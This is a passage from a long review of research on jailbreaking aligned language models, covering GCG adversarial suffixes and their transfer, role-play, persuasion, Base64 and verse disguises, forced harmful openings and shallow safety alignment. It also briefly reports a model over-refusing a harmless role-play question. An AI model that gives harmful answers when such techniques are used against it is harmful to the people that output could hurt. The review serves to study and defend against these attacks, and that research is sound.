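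The evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. They compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, but the flawed proof gives no reason to believe it. Similarly, a defence may be sound even though its inventors tested it badly.

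Carlini and colleagues adapted this idea to text. A model will continue almost any prompt ending in "Barack" with "Obama". But if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. So there is at least one context in which "Barack" leads to a closing bracket. The test is whether an attack can find such a context when given only the closing bracket as its target output.

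In general, let p be the fixed text ("Barack"), s the context placed before it, and q the next token. The team first searched by brute force. They took many texts p from Wikipedia and, for each one, ran the model on

Gen(s ‖ p)

for every context s of a given length, or for a million random ones if there were too many. They kept the texts for which the next token was nearly always the same, and chose the least likely alternative as the target q. They fixed the probability of the target at one in a million. The attack then received p and q, and passed if it found any context s′ for which

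Gen(s′ ‖ p) = q.

The attack did not have to find the same context as brute force. The attacker could not change p, which came between the attacker's tokens and the output, much as the marker does in a chat.

Although the targets are rare, each one should have many solutions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an attacker who controls two tokens can write about 2.5 billion contexts. If one in a million works, there are roughly 2,500 solutions.

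The team made eight sets of tests, in which the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. They also repeated the tests with up to ten times as many tokens, which should have made them easier. The share of tests that each method passed was:

| Tokens the attacker controlled | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
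| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Carlini et al. used only test cases that brute force had already solved, so brute force scores 100% by construction. ARCA failed to find a solution in almost nine out of ten cases, and it still failed in more than two thirds when given ten times the tokens.

A comparison with pure guessing makes these results look worse. If one context in a million works, the probability that a million random draws include at least one solution is

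1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

By the same formula, guessing would match ARCA's 11.1% after about 118,000 draws and GBDA's 3.1% after about 31,000. The comparison is rough, because ARCA and GBDA may have tried fewer texts. Still, according to Athalye and colleagues, if random search succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, that is a sign that the gradient-based attack isn't working properly.

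### How much the tests prove

The team ran the tests only on GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. Every target was harmless. They argued that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model, so a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on Vicuna. This seems right, and it fits the earlier results, in which both methods did far better on GPT-2.

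The harmless targets are not much of a problem either, because the search algorithm has to raise a token's probability whether the token is a closing bracket or a curse. The rarity of the solutions might matter. ARCA got toxic phrases out of GPT-2 in 84% of the earlier trials, so it can find some solutions, but the tests show that it misses most of the rare ones. Nobody knows how rare the solutions for Vicuna were.

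The failures on Vicuna show that solutions, if there were any, were hard for ARCA to find. If every trial on Vicuna had a solution about as well hidden as those in the tests, ARCA would have succeeded in around 11% of the trials, compared with the 8% it achieved. The models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but a result like Vicuna's is quite compatible with a model that an attacker could have broken every time.

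An attack could pass the tests and still be too weak. If only one in a trillion inputs made a model give a harmful answer, an attack that finds every one-in-a-million solution could still miss it. Carlini and colleagues therefore present their tests as a minimum that future attacks should meet.

### The conjecture

Carlini et al. (2023) conjectured that a better text attack might succeed against an aligned model, because images could already make such a model produce harmful output and the existing text attacks missed solutions that were known to exist.

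The second point removes an objection to the conjecture but doesn't directly support it. If ARCA is weak, its failures don't count against the existence of harmful inputs, but its weakness isn't evidence that such inputs exist.

The image attacks are better evidence, but an image can be encoded as vectors that match no token. Token vectors are scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions, and harmful vectors could in principle all lie in the gaps between them. The conjecture therefore depended on some combination of about 30 tokens having much the same effect as an image. That was a reasonable guess, given how many combinations there are, but the 2023 experiments could not confirm it.

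### The attack of July 2023

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) confirmed this by describing an automated text attack that worked on aligned models. Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers.

The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short string of text, usually one that looks like gibberish, to a harmful request. Like the earlier attacks, GCG optimizes a surrogate objective, which here is to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request. Like ARCA, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model to score them. The main change to the search was small. GCG considers replacements at every position in the string at each step, whereas earlier methods picked one position and looked for a better token there. The team also looked for universal strings, which work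 on many different requests.

Zou et al. (2023) compared GCG with GBDA and AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, on Vicuna and on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had trained for safety with RLHF. In one experiment, the model had to output an exact harmful text, 16 tokens long on average. In another, they optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

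| Method | Exact text, Vicuna | Exact text, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

The results for Llama 2 matter more than those for Vicuna, which had very little safety training. A single string defeated Llama 2's safety training on 84% of requests that had not been used to find it. Carlini et al. had conjectured that such an attack might exist.

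The Vicuna results also show that both the target output and the search method mattered. AutoPrompt, then three years old, did as well as GCG on new requests. In the June experiments, the attacker had to make the model curse in the middle of a harmless conversation. In July, the user had already asked for something harmful, and the model only had to agree. This is probably easier, since agreeing to a request is a more natural reply than cursing unprovoked. The earlier attacks may therefore have looked weak partly because their target output was harder to produce.

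### Strings that carried over to other models

More surprisingly, the strings worked on models whose weights the team had never seen. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking an open model from Meta and had not set out to attack commercial products. While they were discussing the results, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and it worked.

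Strings optimised to attack one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them with 388 harmful requests to commercial models.

| Model (2023 versions) | Request alone | With one string | With several strings, counting any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
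| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The headline figures come from the last column, which favors the attacker by allowing several tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the team also generated eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different totals, including 53.6% for GPT-4.

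Transfer makes white-box attacks relevant to products that keep their weights secret, because an attacker can search for an attack string on an open model and then use it against the product. Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings transferred especially well to the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

In the same table, attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and far less often on Claude 2 than on Claude 1. This could suggest that newer models were safer, but Zou and colleagues thought the numbers might be misleading. A string optimised on Vicuna is a fairly indirect way to attack Claude 2, and the team did get harmful output from Claude 2 when a person also prepared the conversation by hand. For GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked.

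### Cost and reliability

Later work did not overturn the main result but found GCG slow and erratic. Nasr and colleagues note that the search usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an average of 12 hours per string on an A100, a data-centre processor. The search became harder on models that had been further fine-tuned or trained against attacks.

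Transfer was less dependable than the 2023 figures suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three strings from each of the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used, and judged the answers with a safety classifier instead of a search for refusal phrases. The strings worked on some models but caused no increase in harmful answers on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had been trained with RLHF or a similar method. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

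Even attacks optimised directly on the target model often failed. Strings optimised on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues concluded that models trained with human preferences are extremely robust to such strings, but they did not rule out the existence of transferable strings.

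Carlini et al. (2023) had warned against inferring robustness from failed attacks. A later study drew that inference, and its own results show the problem. The researchers optimised three strings on two sizes of Llama 2 together. Two of the strings produced no harmful answers from those models, which implies that the third produced some. A working string therefore existed, and two of the three searches failed to find one. Zou and colleagues had also found a string that worked on most requests to the smaller Llama 2. The difference between training methods is probably real, and it matters in practice if it makes attacks more expensive. But it measures how hard a model is to jailbreak with GCG, which may differ from how hard it is to jailbreak in general.

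*AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeds on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of those to Llama-3-8B, and attributes the low figure to Meta's strong safety training. That may be correct, but the figure would also be low if GCG's search happened to work badly on Llama 3.

Transfer to larger commercial models has since become rare, at least for prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised injection strings on a small Qwen model. The strings succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had tuned the strings to the target models, so the low rates show only that this kind of transfer now mostly fails.

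Researchers testing image classifiers could rely on automated attacks, which found adversarial examples much better than any person could. But for language models, Rando and colleagues describe automated searches through text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say that the strongest attacks often come from human experts. They accept that newer models may fail less often on typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based text attacks unreliable and generally recommend other methods. In 2025, they used a mixture of automated searches and human attackers to break twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

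## The kinds of jailbreak and the gaps in safety training they use

Most jailbreaks that people write by hand are readable requests with a persona, an excuse or an odd style, unlike GCG's strings of gibberish. By April 2023, users were voting for their favourites on a website called Jailbreak Chat. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), published in July, the same month as GCG, proposed that these attacks work because safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still use these terms to classify attacks.

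### The two failure modes

A chat model's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals usually don't conflict. In a competing-objectives attack, the attacker writes a prompt that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by doing something the rest of its training strongly discourages. For example, the user may ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction tuning rewards the model for following this harmless instruction, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. Carlini and colleagues had used gradients to force a harmful opening, whereas in this attack the user simply asks for a friendly one.

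Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. Let C be the set of inputs that a model can understand and act on, and S the set of inputs on which its refusal training takes effect. The attacker looks for a way to put a harmful request into

C \ S,

the part of C that lies outside S. The main example in the paper is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models learned to read it during pretraining, but their safety training probably included few harmful requests written that way. Wei and colleagues could only infer this, since they had no access to the training data of OpenAI or Anthropic.

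They tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, with black-box access. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models, so the companies could already have trained against these requests. They tried 30 methods on each request, including a control that sent it unchanged, and labelled the answers by hand. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate or useless.

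| Attack | Weakness | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | None | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on typical refusal wording | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Popular role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Question and answer in Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination for each model | Both | 94% | 84% |
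| Any of 28 attacks | Both | 100% | 100% |

With only 32 requests, small differences between these percentages mean little. But the best combinations did just as well on 317 further requests that the team had not seen while designing the attacks, succeeding on 93% of them against GPT-4 and 89% against Claude v1.3.

Two controls support the competing-objectives explanation. When the team replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules about refusal wording in another prompt, so that it encouraged apologies, that prompt's success rate fell from 25% to zero. An extra instruction was therefore not enough unless it made refusing awkward.

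### Setting helpfulness against refusal

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to play a character who would answer the forbidden question. The model then can't refuse without disobeying the user's instruction to stay in character. Anyone with a chat window can try this. The most popular role-play prompt of April 2023 succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4, but never on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless question asked in the same way, and for every request, at least one of the other attacks worked on it.

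Tricks of this kind still have some effect on newer models. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) used a program to tune a mixture of nine known techniques, including role-play and gradual escalation, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The success rate peaked at 55%.

In a persuasion attack, the user gives the model reasons to comply instead of a character to play. The user claims a profession, a good purpose or urgency, and the model has learned from human writing that people respond to such appeals. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. Researchers at the security company LayerX found the loophole and told Anthropic weeks before the article appeared, but it was still open at publication. Closing it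 might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks, which is the usual difficulty with dual-use requests.

Gradual steering spreads the request over a conversation. The user starts with something harmless, and each later message goes only slightly further than the last, so no single message has to look alarming. To refuse, the model must break off a conversation in which it has been cooperating. The attack requires only ordinary chat access. Rando and colleagues list such conversations, along with personas and social pressure, among the successful attacks that automated searches have difficulty finding.

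### Requests in unfamiliar forms

Codes and ciphers are the clearest case of mismatched generalization, because they disguise a request without changing its meaning. Against GPT-4, Base64 worked on 34% of requests when both question and answer were encoded, but on only 9% with just the question encoded and 6% with just the answer. Because encoding the answer as well made such a difference, the attack probably doesn't work only by stopping the model from recognising the question. Wei and colleagues think the model's own partial answer normally helps it to start refusing, and that encoding the answer weakens this effect. Encoding may therefore work partly as an agreeable opening does, by making the model less likely to start refusing.

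Languages that are rare in the training data offer a similar gap if a model can follow instructions in them but refuses harmful requests less reliably. An attacker only has to translate a request and enter it in a chat window. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent a disguise for a request, it produced Spanish with digits in place of some letters.

Jailbreaks that rely on style are harder to classify than those that use a cipher. A poem in plain English uses words that appear throughout a model's safety training, but a harmful request written in verse may still differ enough from the training examples that the model answers it.

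### Harmful requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models. Each model received each poem once, with no follow-up. On average, the poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20, and GPT-5 Nano to none.

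Twenty poems written by the researchers say little about verse in general, so the team also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark into verse. They compared the results with those for the original prose:

| Developer | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
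| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Verse made unsafe answers about five times as common overall. The paper also mentions an 18-fold increase, which matches the result for one model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. "Universal" is too strong a word for the technique, because it worked on only about one in twenty requests to Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

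Three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The judges could call an answer unsafe for cooperating with a harmful request even if it contained no usable detail, so some of these successes may not have helped an attacker. Bisconti and colleagues argue their rates are probably too low because they judged conservatively. But they note that language models tend to label too many answers as harmful, which would make the rates too high.

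*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 systems with requests in five literary disguises, including bureaucratic prose, theological debate and stream of consciousness. Direct requests got an unsafe answer 3.8% of the time and disguised ones about 55% of the time, with the rate for each style ranging from 37% to 65%. The Spokesman-Review reports that the researchers used poetry to trick 31 systems, but that number comes from this study, which followed the group's work on poetry and left verse out.

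The models in this second study were more recent and varied just as much. Disguised requests succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16% on Claude Opus 4.6, 30% on GPT-5.4, 73% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 77% on Grok 4.20. The judges had to call an answer unsafe when in doubt. Doubtful answers are probably more common when the request is disguised as a literary exercise, so this rule may have widened the gap between direct and disguised requests, though it can hardly account for a gap of 50 points.

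Neither study completely isolates the effect of style. Galisai and colleagues attached a demanding analytical or interpretive task to each request, and they acknowledge that this sets the model's tendency to complete the task against its refusal training. Verse changes a request's vocabulary and length along with its form. One of the researchers told the German broadcaster DW that it was still unclear why poetry worked so well.

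In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose prompts and 47% of the verse prompts. They took 30 matched pairs of prompts and changed one poetic feature at a time. Removing rhyme from the poems turned five of the 30 results from unsafe answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. But in those seven cases, the rhyme had required replacing a blunt word with a milder one. When the team tested vocabulary directly, moving the blunt words out of the prose and into the poems changed the outcomes consistently, while swapping in more neutral words did not.

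They also recorded which parts of the prompt the model gave most weight to while answering. A simple classifier could use these records to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, so the model did process them differently. But the classifier was much worse at predicting which prompts of either kind would get an unsafe answer. They concluded that no single feature of verse was decisive, and that poems worked by combining many irregularities and avoiding the words that usually trigger a refusal.

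If that is right, verse works partly by replacing sensitive words with synonyms, which Wei and colleagues had already listed as a form of mismatched generalization. This explanation also fits o3's refusals, which depended on blunt wording. But the evidence comes from small tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, and changing a poem's rhyme usually changes its rhythm and syntax too.

### Attacks that fit neither description well

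Some attackers fill a very long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. The attack needs only chat access and a model that accepts long inputs. This attack could count as competing objectives, because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern, or as mismatched generalization, because safety training may contain few inputs of that length. Rando and colleagues say that long inputs dilute safeguards. In 2023, an attack with only a few examples, written in the JSON data format, worked on 53% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3.

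Optimised strings such as GCG's are just as hard to classify. The search tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, which suggests competing objectives, but the string itself resembles nothing in the safety training data. The search needs white-box access to some model, and the strings now rarely transfer to the largest commercial models, at least in tests of prompt injection.

In repeated random variation, the attacker makes small arbitrary changes to a request and resends it until one version gets through. This requires only the model's outputs. The method relies on refusals being somewhat inconsistent across wordings, which neither failure mode explains. The 2023 results show that trying many different attacks also helps. The best single attack on Claude v1.3 worked on 84% of requests, but for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

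Images and audio can also carry attacks. In white-box trials by Carlini and colleagues, adversarial images worked every time on small open models. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the two failure modes to models that accept images. However, the same method also works on image classifiers that have no safety training, so although safety training presumably missed such images, that gap explains little about why the attacks succeed.

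### Models that attack other models

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request so that another step could disguise them. The resulting attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues expected an arms race in which models would help defeat their own safeguards.

In later methods such as PAIR and TAP, the attacking model writes a request, reads the target's reply and revises the request. AutoDAN-Turbo also builds a library of strategies for future attempts. These methods can use any of the weaknesses described above, and differ from other attacks in using a model to search for effective requests. Unlike GCG, they produce readable text and need no gradients.

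Gautam and colleagues, at Microsoft, let a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the program that generates the attacks. After each change, a fixed test scored the new attacks, mainly on how often they succeeded, but also on their variety and how many types of harm and target models they covered. The agent kept a change only if the score rose. It could also read the judges' comments on individual attempts and keep notes from one round to the next.

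The team tested whether this freedom mattered by running the agent for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules. In the later rounds, the attacks succeeded on average 46% of the time when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new written techniques, and 79% when it could change anything in the program. Many of the agent's inventions under the freest rules combined two or more older techniques, which fits the strong results for combinations in 2023.

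The team then collected the attacks into fixed sets of 200 prompts. One set, tested on models that the agent had not attacked during the search, succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best older set. Another set, developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, improved on older attacks by up to 16 points on frontier models, where those attacks mostly failed. Part of the advantage may come from novelty, since developers could have trained their models on the older public prompts. Producing both sets cost $116 and took about 15 hours, with access only through the models' ordinary interfaces.

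### Does the account predict which attacks succeed?

An explanation of jailbreaks is more useful if it can predict which attacks will work. An attack that relies on mismatched generalization needs an input that the model understands but its refusal training doesn't cover. Sending harmless requests in the same form tests whether the model understands it. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, so a Base64 attack on it should fail. The attack did fail, getting harmful answers to only 3% of requests, while 91% of the replies were too confused or off-topic to classify.

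The second condition is hard to check, because an outsider usually can't tell what refusal training covers except by trying an attack. Base64 worked on 38% of requests to Claude v1.3, while replacing letters with similar-looking digits worked on none. One can explain the difference afterwards by saying that the training covered the digits and missed Base64, but nobody could have predicted it from the theory. The idea of competing objectives has a similar gap, since it identifies a conflict between goals but doesn't predict which goal will prevail. Asking for an agreeable opening creates the same conflict in any chat model, yet it sometimes worked on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3.

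An attack labelled "poems" was among the 30 methods tested in 2023, and it worked on only 12% of requests to either model. The theory is consistent with the far higher rates found in 2025, but it doesn't explain why verse worked on 72% of requests to DeepSeek's models and 5% of those to Anthropic's. That difference depends on training details that the companies mostly don't publish.

Combinations offer a somewhat better test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the mixture lies further from anything in its safety training. The 2023 figures allow a rough check. On Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal wording and Base64 worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests. If their failures were independent, an attacker who tried all three separately would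 succeed at least once on

1 − (1.00 × 0.84 × 0.62) ≈ 48%

of requests. Putting all three into one prompt worked on 66%. On GPT-4, the same calculation gives 61%, against 56% for the real combination. The failures were probably not independent, since some requests are harder than others, and that would make the combinations look better by comparison. Still, this is modest support from 32 requests.

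*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail remains poorly understood. Wei and colleagues described their own evidence as indirect. Still, their theory helped them design attacks that outperformed most of the popular ones at the time. It is more useful for deciding where to look for a weakness than for determining whether a particular model has it.

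### Would larger models or stronger safeguards help?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would solve neither problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to the quantity that RLHF maximises in the method of Ouyang and colleagues, which has roughly the form

reward − β · (distance from the starting model) + γ · (skill at predicting ordinary text).

The last two terms stop the model from drifting too far as training increases its reward, and β and γ set their weight. Even safety training therefore sacrifices some safety to keep the model good at other things, and adding parameters doesn't change the formula. This shows that a trade-off exists, but not that it must be large or that the model must comply with any particular harmful request.

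Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, reach a related conclusion from the structure of the network. Let X be the vectors that represent a harmful prompt, and let Y be a direction in the model's final internal state that separates answering from refusing. They study

R = P(J\*Y).

J describes how small changes to X alter the final state, and J\*Y is the change to the input that moves that state most strongly along Y. P removes any part of that change that would affect how the model represents the harmful meaning of the request. If R isn't zero, a small change to the input can move the model towards answering without changing that representation.

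Chen and colleagues prove that several standard parts of a language model contribute to R unless special conditions hold. The remaining parts would have to cancel those contributions on every harmful input while still supporting good answers to harmless ones. They call this a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. The result depends on assumptions about how a model represents harm, and it concerns small changes to vectors, which may not correspond to any text a person could type.

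The argument about mismatched generalization is that a larger model understands more kinds of input, but safety training covers them only if somebody extends it. Base64 fits this argument well, since GPT-4 could read it and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. But the popular role-play prompts worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 had also received more safety training.

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models consistently refused poems more often than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because the smaller models failed to work out what the poems were asking for, but their figures are mixed. The share of unsafe answers to the 1,200 verse prompts rose with size in the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% for Nano to 3.7% for Mini and 6.1% for the full model. In OpenAI's open-weight pair it fell with size, from 23% for the 20-billion-parameter model to 9% for the 120-billion-parameter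 one. For the three sizes of Gemini 2.5, it was between 64% and 67%.

The developer mattered much more than the model's size. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is far more capable than GPT-4 was and still failed on most of the literary disguises, which supports the claim that scale alone won't help. The differences between developers also suggest that some have found a defense that helps, at least against prompts that nobody had tuned to their models. The studies don't show whether that defense was better safety training or a separate filter.

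Wei and colleagues also argued for safety-capability parity, meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, won't recognise a harmful question or answer written in it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, gave unsafe answers to only 0.6% of the verse prompts, so a small model can handle at least one unfamiliar style. But it gave unsafe answers to 26% of the prompts using Galisai and colleagues' literary disguises, a rate well above those of the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

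Parity may not be strictly necessary, because a filter can block text it can't interpret. A filter that rejected all Base64 would stop the attack without decoding it, but it would also block harmless requests from programmers, who use Base64 for ordinary work. A filter that can interpret less of its input must block more harmless requests to give the same protection.

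## How refusal works inside the model, and why it is easily overridden

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization describe which inputs get past safety training, but not what the training changed inside the model. With an open-weight model, researchers can study this directly by comparing the chat model with the pretrained model it was built from, or by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Two studies did this in 2024, and both found that refusal depended on surprisingly little. One traced it to the first few tokens of the answer, and the other to a single direction in the model's activations.

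### The first few tokens

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

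The team then tried openings like these on the base models. Without an opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the team began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even the least effective opening lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so a base model can already complete a refusal if it is given the first few words. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin its answers with those words.

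To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models one token at a time. They paired each harmful request x with a harmful answer y, which they got from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, both models received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and each gave a probability to every possible next token v. The difference between their predictions is

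D_k = Σ_v P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they disagree more. For example, if there were only two possible next tokens, and the chat model gave them probabilities of 98% and 2% while the base model gave 2% and 98%, the divergence would be about 3.7.

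For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example refusals that people write don't start with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the language model writes. A model that reliably opens with an apology almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that most of the training signal falls on a refusal's early tokens, because the base model already predicts the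 rest well from the start of the refusal. Its predictions for the later tokens therefore hardly change.

### Why a harmful opening is enough

Carlini and colleagues had used a short harmful opening as their surrogate objective because it was cheap to compute. Shallow alignment explains why such openings also work so well. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₂h₃… the rest. In an extreme case, safety training might produce

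P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂h₃… | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0.

The model withholds the harmful answer only because it never writes the first token. If an attacker gets that token in place another way, the model is certain to write the rest of the answer.

Real models are less extreme, though the tendency is strong. Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 chat model to begin its reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. It gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time with five forced tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. Anyone running an open model can write the start of its reply this way, though someone typing into a chat window can't. In 2024, Anthropic also offered developers this option for Claude, as a way to steer its answers.

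The same account applies to attacks that simply sample many answers under unusual randomness settings. Eventually the model produces an opening that isn't a refusal, and the answer continues from there. This worked on 54.9% of the same requests to Llama 2.

Fine-tuning gave further evidence that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a response. Training the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the team repeated the training with a penalty that mainly kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Protecting these few positions preserved most of the refusals, at least against that kind of training.

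### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to make alignment deeper with what they call safety recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The text is incoherent, and a human labeller would be unlikely to write it, but it trains the model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 of these examples. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise they included 1 to 100 tokens of it. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to keep the model useful.

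| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. The results for forced openings are the least surprising, because the model was trained on openings of exactly these lengths. GCG and varied sampling are better tests because neither was used in training. Both became less effective, but GCG still worked on nearly one request in five. Qi and colleagues expected that attacks designed for the new model might do better.

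Retraining seemed to make the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the original Llama 2's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. But the comparison used general requests, so it was a weak test of over-refusal.

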